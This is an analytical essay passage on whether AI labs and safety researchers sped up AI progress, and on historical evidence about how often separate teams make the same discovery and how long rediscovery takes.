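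The same question came up in mid-2023, in an online discussion about whether it helps to have a careful company among the leading laboratories. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought AI forward by 3–5 months. The commenter distrusted the argument that "others would have done it anyway" because it assumes too much certainty about what would otherwise have happened. A new competitor also shows investors that competition is possible, which brings in more competitors.

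The commenter thought Anthropic was close to being OpenAI's only competitor, since Google had not been a serious one for seven months and nobody else had released anything at their level. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at the level of GPT-4 without the plug-ins and code-running tool it added. Instead, OpenAI now had to respond to a version of Anthropic's model that could take in 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. The commenter attributed most of the 3–5 months to OpenAI releasing both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic.

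The person defending careful laboratories called it "a big leap" to infer that releasing a product earlier makes transformative AI arrive earlier by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Investment might depend mainly on how capable the best visible systems were, in which case GPT-4 would have brought in most of the money when it came out. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later.

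The commenter replied that the effects compound, so a product's head start is only a lower bound on the acceleration. The defender did not see how moving a set of events three months earlier could move the outcome by more than three months if all of the events were going to happen anyway. The formula above supports the defender, unless Anthropic also made the field grow faster.

An acceleration of 3–5 months in nine is very large, because it means the field would have needed 12 to 14 months without Anthropic to get as far as it did in nine. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched ChatGPT together with GPT-4, the earlier launch accounts for at most three and a half months, and only if that whole gain carried through to the final outcome. The commenter did not say what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have sped up its work.

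### Being right when the field is wrong

In 2021, Beth Barnes, a reader who later founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, told Christiano that a few people with a correct view can count for as much as a much larger group. Her argument applies only if people worried about AI safety are broadly right about AI.

The effect on a head count is simple to work out. If safety-minded people are a fraction s of the field and each contributes w times as much as an average colleague, their share of the progress is

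ws / (ws + 1 − s)

If s is 1%, the safety community accounts for 9% of the progress when w is 10 and about a third when w is 50. Nobody has measured w, but the condition in Barnes's argument makes a high value harder to dismiss. Speeding up AI could be disastrous if the safety community is right about AI, but probably does little harm if the community is wrong. The case in which the community is right is also the one in which a head count understates its contribution. Barnes still thought that Christiano's overall point stood.

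People took up her argument again in an online exchange in mid-2026. One participant repeated Christiano's point that safety researchers do a much larger share of safety work than of capabilities work. A critic replied that this had been more plausible before Anthropic existed, and much more plausible before OpenAI did. The critic thought those two companies were responsible for a huge proportion of the last decade's progress and that both had very close ties to safety researchers. The critic also wanted to count helping to found a laboratory as capabilities work, which would mean the safety community did a very significant share of that work over the decade.

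The first participant accepted much of this account of the past and thought Barnes's comment had held up. When few researchers took AGI seriously, a large share of those who did were concerned about safety, which is why safety-minded people ended up helping to create the laboratories. By 2026 belief in AGI was "in the water supply", so the participant expected that persuading one more person to work on AI safety would speed up AI development much less, but was not certain and asked for arguments or data to the contrary. The defender of careful laboratories had made a similar concession in 2023, having worried more about acceleration in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT was out.

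The critic answered that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. In the critic's view, people who think for themselves about what advanced AI will be like still do the most to speed it up, because they work out what to build next and often build it. The critic believed that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind partly because its staff took superintelligence more seriously than most researchers did, including most of those at OpenAI and DeepMind.

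Barnes and the critic may both be right about the past. If w was high in 2015 and has since fallen, the community could have caused a large acceleration that its new members will not repeat. They disagree about how far w has fallen. The critic cites Anthropic and METR as examples, and thinks Barnes underestimates how much they contributed to acceleration. Anthropic's success has other possible explanations, including its founders' experience at OpenAI.

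A 2025 essay criticising Anthropic's founders argued that without their earlier work on scaling up GPT, it was plausible that nobody would have developed a product like ChatGPT. One reader agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly shortened timelines, but thought it better that language models came early, because if companies had scaled them up later, better computer chips would have made everything happen faster. The essay's defender pointed out that the race after ChatGPT had increased investment in chips.

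The other piece is a story about a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or a movement concerned with AI risk. Language models become familiar only in 2025, as dull office software, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. But once companies see that larger models are profitable, they scale them up very quickly, and by 2027 they have nearly caught up with a fast forecast for the real world. In this story the wait is long, but the pass-through is close to zero. Its author warned that none of it was evidence, and the essay isn't evidence either. But the two pieces show that someone can believe the work would have come years later and still think AGI would have arrived at nearly the same time.

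### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement would go away if everyone removed the same unit. Christiano's figure of a few days is for one person, Habryka's 8–16 weeks is for one product, and the 3–5 months is for one company. These factual questions would remain:

- When would a laboratory without former OpenAI staff have had a working RLHF system, and how much sooner once it saw that chatbots could make money?
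- How much worse is imitation learning than RLHF if developers start from the same model and use the same amount of human labour, and does the answer change when they judge a model by its worst answers?
- Before 2020, how many groups both believed in scaling up language models and had the money to try? This sets k for anyone who wants to remove OpenAI or the whole safety community.
- Would GPT-4 have drawn in the same money and people in March 2023 if ChatGPT had not come first?
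- What share of the money that followed ChatGPT went towards building AGI, and what was the share before?
- Did OpenAI release ChatGPT or GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic, and if so, by how many weeks?
- Did any of this work raise the rate at which AI improves, or did it only give the field a head start of fixed length?

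## How often separate teams make the same discovery

Researchers have spent a century studying how common multiples are. Christiano's view of technology predicts many of them, and Habryka's predicts mostly singletons.

The published figures could support either a high or a low estimate of how often separate teams make the same discovery. More than half of the most famous inventions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had several people working on them separately. In counts that cover every paper or project in a field, the share is usually a few per cent, and one count of US patents gives 0.02%. These studies differ in which discoveries they start from, what they count as the same discovery, and how far apart in time two discoveries can be.

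### Lists of famous cases

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases. Well-known cases include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both arrived at.

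Such a list shows that multiples happen but not how often, because nobody listed the discoveries made only once. The 148 multiples would be about half of all comparable discoveries if there were 300 in total, but only 0.5% if there were 30,000. Ogburn and Thomas also wrote, in a line that the website Heleo quotes, that further research could extend their list considerably, so its length depends partly on how long they looked. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery.

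Merton responded to the problem of missing singletons by arguing that few real ones exist. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, many discoveries are only apparent singletons because other people working towards the same result stopped when they saw it in print. Merton's evidence included Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

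Cavendish is a useful case because his results were unpublished, so they couldn't lead others to abandon the same work. But an unpublished result that nobody repeated is much harder for historians to notice, so the known cases like his are bound to seem to support Merton. His general claim is also very hard to test, because people seldom leave a record of the projects they drop. Almost any discovery with one known discoverer might be one that others were working towards and gave up once it was published.

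Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful than he had been two years earlier. If one co-discoverer had failed, the discovery would still have been made, since we know another succeeded. But Merton wrote that this "inevitability" holds only under poorly identified conditions, because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it without success. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time.

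This makes it hard to use multiples to estimate the effect of removing a large group. A multiple is evidence that λ was high with all the actual rivals at work, but it might not have stayed high if half of them had never entered the field. Merton also thought that others would eventually repeat everything a scientific genius had found, but that it would take a considerable number of them. Removing such a person would therefore delay many results at once, each with its own waiting time.

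### Potter's count of major inventions

Brian Potter gave the list a denominator. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an article in his newsletter Construction Physics, started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect. He kept those from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all, and checked whether anyone else had worked on each one. He counted three kinds of multiple:

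- *Descriptions.* Somebody else had described the idea, including a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs did, although he probably never built one and the materials of the time were not good enough.
- *Serious attempts.* Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, and failed. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded with the same general approach.
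- *Successes or near-successes.* Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both made working light bulbs, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

At least one of these applied to 105 of the 190 inventions (55%). Of the 190, 72 (38%) had several successes or near-successes.

Potter tried to exclude inventors who copied others. He did not count Thomas Hancock as independent, because Hancock apparently began working on vulcanised rubber only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he did not exclude inventors just because they might have heard of other people's efforts, and he generally accepted claims of independence in the literature. He says some cases were judgement calls. Elisha Gray, who was a few hours behind Alexander Graham Bell in the race to patent the telephone, could count as having made a serious attempt or only as having described the idea. Another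 such case was Vasily Petrov, who discovered the electric arc before Humphry Davy but does not seem to have tried to make a lamp from it.

For replaceability, the 38% is more useful than the 55%. Lilienfeld's patent application shows that someone else could think of the transistor, but it helps little in working out who would have built one in the 1950s if Bell Labs had not.

Even the 38% is probably too high as an estimate of how often somebody else would have succeeded soon. Potter set no limit on the time between two inventions and allowed considerable differences in design. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval's 1882 steam turbine, for example, was a different type from the one Charles Parsons invented in 1884. Similarly, the historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, though many early bulbs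 weren't practical. An estimate of when a practical bulb would have arrived without Edison should count only the few inventors who were close to making one.

Potter may also have missed some rivals, since inventors who gave up early often left no record. But historians search much harder for forerunners of the light bulb than for those of an ordinary gadget. He wanted to repeat the exercise with less prominent inventions but thought it would be hard, because hardly anyone writes about them.

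The share of multiples stayed roughly constant from 1800 to 1970, although there may have been fewer multiple successes in the twentieth century. It was also similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. This is some reason to expect a similar share in a newer field such as AI, but Potter had only about 11 inventions per decade and could easily have missed a trend.

### Counts of whole fields

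Other researchers have started from every project or paper in a field, successful or not, and found far smaller shares than Potter's. Clancy reviews most of these studies in *How common is independent discovery?*

The oldest study is a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom carried out in 1966 and published in *Competition in Science* (1974). He asked 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever published their results before they did. Sixty-three percent said this had happened to them, but only 1.2% said somebody had already scooped them on the project they were working on at the time.

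Clancy assumes the average respondent was halfway through the project, which makes the chance of being scooped about 2.5% over a whole project. That fits the career figure quite well, since a scientist who completes 40 projects with a 2.5% risk on each has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result, and some may have counted a paper that overlapped with only part of their own, which would make the figure too high. The figure also leaves out projects that scientists had abandoned after being scooped, and cases where they had not yet heard that a rival had beaten them, which makes it too low. Because the survey counts only scientists who were scooped, it does not directly measure the share of discoveries made more than once.

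The most reliable count comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit and release dates to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They counted two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50% similar, and two teams as racing if both deposited their structures before either became public.

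In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden followed a week later. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team, whose paper was under review when Irvine's came out, wrote that the two structures were essentially identical in how the proteins fitted together.

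Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or just under 5%. (Clancy gives 2.9%, from an earlier version of the study.)

The 50% rule may count some proteins that are related but different, although Hill and Stein got similar results when they required a perfect match. Most of the other errors make the share too low:

- They left out ties and any race in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart.
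- Their main count also leaves out teams that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Teams that gave up before collecting data do not appear at all.
- Many of the 67,297 structures are follow-up work on proteins whose shape was already public, so nobody could have raced to be first.

Structural biologists overestimate their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to guess the chance of it happening between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, but the rate in the archive's records was about 3%. Only 9% of those invited took part, and scientists who worried about being scooped may have been more likely to respond. Still, the gap is a reason for caution when people who worked on a result, such as Christiano, recall that others would soon have done it.

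Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new ideas in evolutionary medicine by tracking technical words. They built a dictionary of terms the field had used up to 2006, then looked for new terms between 2007 and 2011 that appeared again in at least one later year. Of the 3,488 terms they found, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. This probably overstates how often separate teams had the same idea, because one author could introduce a word in two papers, and two papers can use the same word for different purposes. But the method also misses cases where authors had the same idea and gave it different names. Clancy thinks 2–3% is plausible.

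Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side, on the theory that they are crediting both papers with one discovery. His program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is less than 0.04%, but most papers could never have qualified, because each needed at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing both had to have their full text available. If only one paper in 100 met these conditions, the share would be nearly 4%. The method also misses any race in which the loser never published or hardly anyone cited the losing paper. In his own account in INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard gives four measures of how similar two papers are, so that users can set their own threshold.

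The lowest figure, 0.02%, comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a case called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, and Clancy got the 0.02% by comparing that number with about 6.3 million successful applications. Some of these cases may not have involved the same invention, but the figure is probably still much too low as a measure of how often people have the same idea, because an inventor who finds a rival's patent has little reason to apply.

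The same office's records also support a much higher estimate. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) found that about 14% of 1.4 million patents were later used to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and try again, so Clancy reduces the figure to at most 8% over roughly a decade, which is 400 times the share from interferences. He gives this estimate little weight because some of the later applicants may have been adapting an invention they already knew about.

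None of these methods can count people who would have made the discovery but dropped out early. Some evidence suggests that such people exist. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5–15%. Presumably, some inventors saw that they were too late.

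The number of recorded multiples depends on how soon researchers share their work. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before publication, which gives two teams plenty of time to finish the same project. Machine-learning researchers often post papers online as soon as they are ready, so a field like theirs could have just as many potential discoverers but far fewer recorded multiples.

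### Promising problems attract more teams

Potter suspected that his figure was so much higher than the others because he had looked only at important inventions, and important problems attract more people. Similarly, Hill and Stein found that papers on structures that teams had raced for received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The average of 26 includes the losing papers, which received about 21% fewer citations than if they had won.

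Potential rivals can't know in advance how many citations a structure will get, so Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many earlier papers covered it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile. If the 60% is relative to the less promising group, the chance rises from about 7% to about 11%. Teams also finished the promising structures more than two months sooner.

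They then ran an experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how promising a project sounded. Participants expected more competition for projects that sounded promising, so the pattern is probably not limited to proteins.

Other studies had similar results. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work attracted more citations were more likely to have been scooped, and Cotropia and Schwartz found that more valuable patents were more likely to block later applications.

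But a rise from 7% to 11% closes only a small part of the gap between the protein studies and Potter's 38%. One reason may be that thousands of structures are above the 90th percentile, while Potter's list has only about 190 inventions from 170 years. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical group, although many of these would have been follow-up work. So the number of teams may rise much faster at the extreme than the comparison between percentiles suggests.

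The time allowed between discoveries probably matters at least as much. Hill and Stein count a second team only if it finishes within the few months before the first team's structure becomes public. Potter could count a second inventor who was years behind, provided that the two had worked independently. If he had required them to finish within six months of each other, many of his multiples would have become singletons. (Turning either figure into a waiting time requires further assumptions, which the next section covers.)

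### How many multiples chance would produce

Multiples can be common even if no particular discovery is inevitable. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, and later the psychologist Dean Simonton explained them with a model in which the number of people who find an idea is a matter of luck. If μ is the average number of discoverers per idea, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly n people find it:

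P(n) = μ<sup>n</sup>e<sup>−μ</sup> / n!

With an average of one discoverer per idea, nobody finds 37% of the ideas, one person finds another 37%, and two or more people find the remaining 26%. Multiples are then 26/63, or about 42%, of the ideas that anyone finds. Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers per idea. A history with as many multiples as Potter's could therefore still have missed more than a third of the ideas within its reach, which makes it hard to argue from a list of multiples that discoveries are inevitable, as Ogburn and Thomas did.

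| Average discoverers per idea (μ) | Ideas nobody finds | Multiples among the ideas found | Chance that a given discoverer has a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 86% |

The last column is 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>, the chance that at least one other person makes the same discovery as a given discoverer. It is higher than the share of multiples because each multiple has at least two discoverers. It is also closer to a measure of replaceability. If μ is 1 and we remove one discoverer at random, somebody else still finds the idea 63% of the time. Hill and Stein's 5% is a share of projects rather than ideas, so it belongs in this column and implies a μ of about 0.05.

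The model unrealistically assumes that every idea is equally easy to find and that discoverers do not affect each other. Suppose instead that half of all ideas attract two discoverers on average and the other half attract none. The overall average is still one, but now 69% of the ideas found are multiples and nobody finds 57% of all ideas, both higher than before. When researchers crowd into the same problems, both multiples and missed ideas become more common.

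The protein races show some crowding. With a μ of 0.05, fewer than 2% of races should involve three or more teams, but Hill and Stein report 5.6%. The other assumption fails because publication stops rivals from finishing, so fewer discoverers are recorded than if everyone had worked in isolation. The model also counts an idea as missed if nobody finds it during the period in question, though somebody may find it later.

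### What to compare RLHF with

These figures lead to very different starting estimates for a technique such as RLHF, depending on the kind of project it is compared with. An ordinary research project has perhaps a 3–5% chance of a rival finishing at almost the same time. For a project that looks promising in advance, about 10% is reasonable. For an invention that changed the world, the chance may be 38% or more based on Potter's figures, which use a much looser limit on timing.

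The number of researchers who might have done the same work on RLHF in 2017 depended on how promising the idea looked then, when they did not know that ChatGPT would succeed. People only ask about RLHF now because of that success, but this does not justify using the figure for world-changing inventions.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all obviously promising ideas have a rival, but only 3% of obscure ones do. Years later, a historian lists 20 great inventions, ten of which had looked promising and ten obscure. On average, 5.3 of them, or about 27%, would have had a rival. Applying this 27% to an idea that looked obscure beforehand gives an estimate about nine times too high. For an idea that looked promising, the estimate is only about half what it should be.

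Clancy reaches a similar conclusion from the studies themselves. He expects a good deal of redundancy in ideas that people can see will be important, and thinks fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Potter's evidence counts slightly against this. The share of multiples on his list was high, even though the list includes some discoveries, such as electrical induction, whose importance people recognised only afterwards. But he did not calculate a separate share for these discoveries, because he thought sorting them out would be very difficult, and he calls the evidence weak.

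The 2017 RLHF paper looks more like one of the obscure ideas, since Christiano recalls little interest in the method at the time. A few per cent is therefore a better starting point than 38%, at least for the chance that another team was about to finish the same work. By 2021, a laboratory with a large language model had a much better reason to want the method, so the figure for promising projects suits the language-model version better. The chance may be higher still for a chatbot built on a model as good as GPT-3.5. An estimator should choose the comparison based on what people knew at the time, before considering how things turned out.

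The estimator should also decide at that stage how broadly to describe the result, since RLHF has many more discoverers under a broad description than under a narrow one. Hill and Stein could test whether their results changed when they required a perfect match instead of 50% similarity. AI techniques have no comparable similarity scale, so someone who already has a view about RLHF can easily pick the description that supports it.

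Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, suggests that some multiple discoveries follow an "unlocking idea" that makes a problem solvable. For example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, after three other mathematicians ended a stalemate of almost twenty years with a breakthrough in 2005. If GPT-3 unlocked RLHF for language models in the same way, the rediscovery rate would have risen sharply after 2020, as Christiano thinks it did.

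Whitty also suggests that simultaneous discovery is less likely when it requires "big machinery", meaning long and difficult bodies of theory that only a few mathematicians can use. Those few tend to coordinate their work. In 1998 a doctoral student, Tom Fowler, proved a conjecture about colouring graphs using such methods, and Whitty thinks the chance of someone else proving it in the same year was very remote. He draws these patterns from examples he chose himself, so they are hypotheses rather than measurements. Training a large language model similarly takes equipment and experience that few groups have. After 2020, many people may have seen the value of RLHF for language models while only a handful were able to try it on a large one, in which case k would have stayed small even as the idea became obvious.

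## How long the wait lasts when the first discoverer is removed

If nobody else had made a discovery by the day it appeared, someone might still have made it a year later. To estimate the wait from the frequency of multiples, we also need to know what happens in the years after the first discoverer drops out. Clancy asks whether somebody else would have come up with relativity if Einstein had died in childhood, and how quickly.

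### From the risk of being scooped to a wait of decades

Clancy imagines a researcher who drops a year-long project that had a 2–3% chance of being scooped during that year, roughly the rate he takes from the studies of scientific papers. He assumes the chance of somebody else publishing the result stays at 2–3% in every later year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then between 0.97<sup>20</sup> and 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 54–67%.

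He thinks one year is probably too short for a typical project. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers both, the yearly chance is about half as large, and the chance that the result is still missing after 20 years is 74–82%. For an important paper, he considers a yearly chance of 10%, which lowers the figure to 12%.

| Yearly chance that somebody else publishes | Average wait | Half of waits are longer than | Nobody after 20 years |
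|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 82% |
| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 23 years | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7 years | 12% |

Clancy concludes that if we erased a typical paper or patent from history, quite plausibly nobody would reproduce it within two decades. He thinks the most important ideas are much more likely to be reproduced, because many more people are looking for them.

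Even the 10% annual rate implies a ten-year wait, far longer than people usually have in mind when they argue about AI. Christiano and Habryka, for example, disagreed over whether ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks or 8–16 weeks. These are estimates of acceleration, so a low pass-through (p) could explain part of the gap. But p would have to be between 0.2% and 0.8% to turn a ten-year wait into an acceleration of 1–4 weeks. If p were 10%, the wait would have to be 10–40 weeks, which means a rediscovery rate (λ) of 1.3 to 5.2 a year. Anybody who gives an estimate in weeks is therefore assuming either that almost none of the delay would have carried through to AGI or that λ was at least ten times Clancy's figure for important papers.

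### The same frequency can give very different waits

Clancy's calculation depends on how long rivals had to finish. The protein records allow a more direct estimate, because the second team in a race had to finish before the first team's structure became public, two to six months later. Hill and Stein count 1,611 races, so about 2.5% of the teams that finished first had a rival who finished within that time. If rivals had six months, λ, the rate at which they finish, is about 0.05 a year and the average wait is 20 years. If they had two months, λ is about 0.15 and the wait is seven years. Among the most promising structures, roughly 11% were in a race. Each race includes at least two structures, so about 6% of the teams that finished first had a rival, and the same calculation gives a wait of about three to eight years.

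These waits are several times shorter than Clancy's 33–50 years, although they come from a similar percentage. They are still measured in years.

Potter's 38% for major inventions is even harder to convert into an average wait, since he set no limit on the time between two inventors. If every second inventor had succeeded within a year of the first, λ would be about 0.5 and the average wait would be two years. If they had taken up to ten years, the average wait would be 21 years.

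Clancy also points out that his calculation treats all ideas alike. Suppose that 3% of projects have a rival who will finish within the year and that nobody will ever attempt the other 97%. The average risk of being scooped is still 3%, but without the first discoverer, each result would arrive either within the year or never, rather than after about 33 years. We therefore can't learn much about RLHF from an average over a whole field unless we also know which kind of project it was.

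### What could make the rate higher in AI

To raise λ from 0.1 to 2 a year, AI would need, for example, four times as many teams, each five times as likely to succeed in a given year. Rates this high do seem to occur. By James Watson's account, competitors were only months behind, or perhaps a year, when he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

The number of teams alone might make a large difference to the wait. In the protein data, the busiest group of proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical one. If the rediscovery rate rose in proportion, it would go from a typical 0.02 a year to about 1 a year, and the average wait would fall from 50 years to about one. This probably overstates the effect, because many of those deposits were follow-up work.

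Teams work faster when they can read their rivals' papers, use the same software and download the same training text, because each has less to work out for itself. But sharing these also makes the teams less independent.

Commercial value also attracts teams, but they often see it only after somebody has succeeded. Companies hurried to build chatbots after they saw how many people wanted ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, they would have lacked much of that reason to hurry, so we can't assume that as many companies would have been in the race as entered it in 2023.

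Growth in computing power is a better reason to expect a high rate, since it mostly does not depend on any one discoverer. A method that fails on a small model may work on a large one, as Christiano found with several extensions of RLHF. When chips become cheap enough, every laboratory that can afford them can try the method at about the same time. This argument is weaker if the discoverer removed is OpenAI, because OpenAI was one of the organisations that showed what larger models could do.

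### Rising and falling rates

Most of these reasons concern things that change over time, so they also count against a constant rate. Clancy himself doubts that the rate stays constant. Researchers may become more likely to notice a missing idea as they fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely as they move on to other subjects.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 in the first year. It could then stay the same, double every year or halve every year:

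| Chance that nobody has made the discovery | Constant rate | Rate doubles each year | Rate halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After 3 years | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| After 5 years | 61% | 5% | 82% |
| After 10 years | 37% | almost 0% | 82% |

If the rate stays constant, the average wait is ten years. If it doubles every year, the average wait is less than three years. If it halves every year, there is an 82% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery, so the average wait is infinite.

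All three cases look the same for the first year. The studies of scooping and racing mostly cover a year or less, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in. Someone who thinks λ for RLHF was only 0.1 in 2017 could still expect a rival by 2020 if interest in the method was growing fast enough.

A rate can also jump when a prerequisite arrives, and until then the number of people trying makes no difference. The transistor seems to have followed this pattern, since the materials were not ready when Lilienfeld described one in 1926. Two decades later, the inventors at Bell Labs worried that researchers at Purdue University would invent it first, and their colleague William Shockley devised a different design within months. The same estimate would have needed very different values of λ in 1926 and 1947.

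Rates can fall for less obvious reasons, such as when a few failed attempts convince a field that a method is a dead end, or when funding moves elsewhere. If nobody had shown that RLHF was practical, the low opinion of it that Christiano met before 2017 could have lasted for some time, even as better models were making that opinion wrong.

### Scientists cut off from each other

Wars and closed borders have sometimes stopped one group of scientists from learning what another had found. In such cases we can in principle see how long the second group takes to make the same discovery.

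The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) first checked how complete the separation was. Arrival stamps from Harvard's librarians show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. There were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

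Iaria and colleagues then looked at papers in 160 leading journals. The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home, but citations to the other camp's prewar research did not fall in the same way. The team concluded that scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it for political reasons.

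They also used a program to measure how similar the titles of papers were, based on the words in them. After 1914, similarity to papers from the other camp fell by half a standard deviation relative to similarity to papers from home. According to Clancy, the two camps' titles grew less similar in each year of the war. They stopped diverging once journals were arriving again, but did not fully regain their earlier similarity.

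For the Cold War, Clancy cites a study of mathematicians by Borjas and Doran (2012). They mainly studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed, but they also documented how different the two countries' mathematics had become. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers overall, yet Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics, they published only 0.06. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had built a school in Moscow in subjects where Americans did much less work than the size of their profession would suggest.

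Both studies show that separated groups end up working on different things, but not that one group tried and failed to find what the other had found. Either group might have made the other's discoveries if it had worked on the same topics. Topics can also diverge for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For example, statistics could be politically dangerous in the Soviet Union, and Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers.

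A title is also a poor guide to a paper's result, because two papers on the same subject can reach different conclusions and a rediscovery can appear under an unfamiliar name. The average similarity of thousands of titles could fall even if both sides made every major discovery.

Before World War I, American biochemists relied on the best research from the opposing camp, while American biologists relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. This suggests that the biochemists could not quickly replace the results they were missing, although their output could also have fallen if they found many of those results a few years late.

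In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. He had asked everybody in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and he expected to solve it with the help of one of them. The wait was long even though at least one capable person wanted the answer. But Diaconis told the story because it was striking, and he would have had little reason to mention a problem that Americans had solved without Soviet help.

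Some rediscoveries came after a short wait. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite launched in August 1961 had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960.

Taken literally, Clancy's 2–3% a year would mean that Americans had not found most of what Soviet mathematicians discovered in the 20 years before the border opened. He is not sure they had missed that much. American mathematicians then began citing Soviet papers much more often, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or Americans may already have found them independently. Clancy suggests measuring rediscovery directly by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had stayed inside the country and checking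 how many had an American equivalent.

These studies are more useful for estimating the effect of a whole community than that of one person. Without Kolmogorov's school, the Americans might have left its subjects alone for decades. But if one of his students had chosen another career, the others would still have been working on the same problems with the same teacher. By analogy, the evidence from divided communities is more relevant to an estimate that removes everyone worried about AI risk than to one that removes only Christiano.

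### Discoveries with no near rival

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks few famous scientists had much effect on when their discoveries were made. In *Leading The Parade* he compares them to the person at the front of a marching band. If the leader wandered off, the band would be confused for a moment and then carry on along its route.

He looks for two signs that a discovery was about to happen anyway. The first is that other people made it at the same time or earlier, as with calculus. The second is that it came very soon after something it depended on, such as a new instrument or new data. He judges that most major scientific discoveries show at least one of these signs. He accepts that the useful question is how many years the discovery would have taken without its discoverer. He suggests that ten years might be near the top of the historical range, but he doesn't know, because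 he has never seen anyone estimate the delays for a long list of discoveries.

Wentworth is describing famous discoveries, so his view is compatible with Clancy's conclusion about typical papers. He expects business to be different, because a company usually succeeds by doing better than its competitors, except in markets where the first company can take everything. On that view, the history of science may be a poor guide to a product like ChatGPT.

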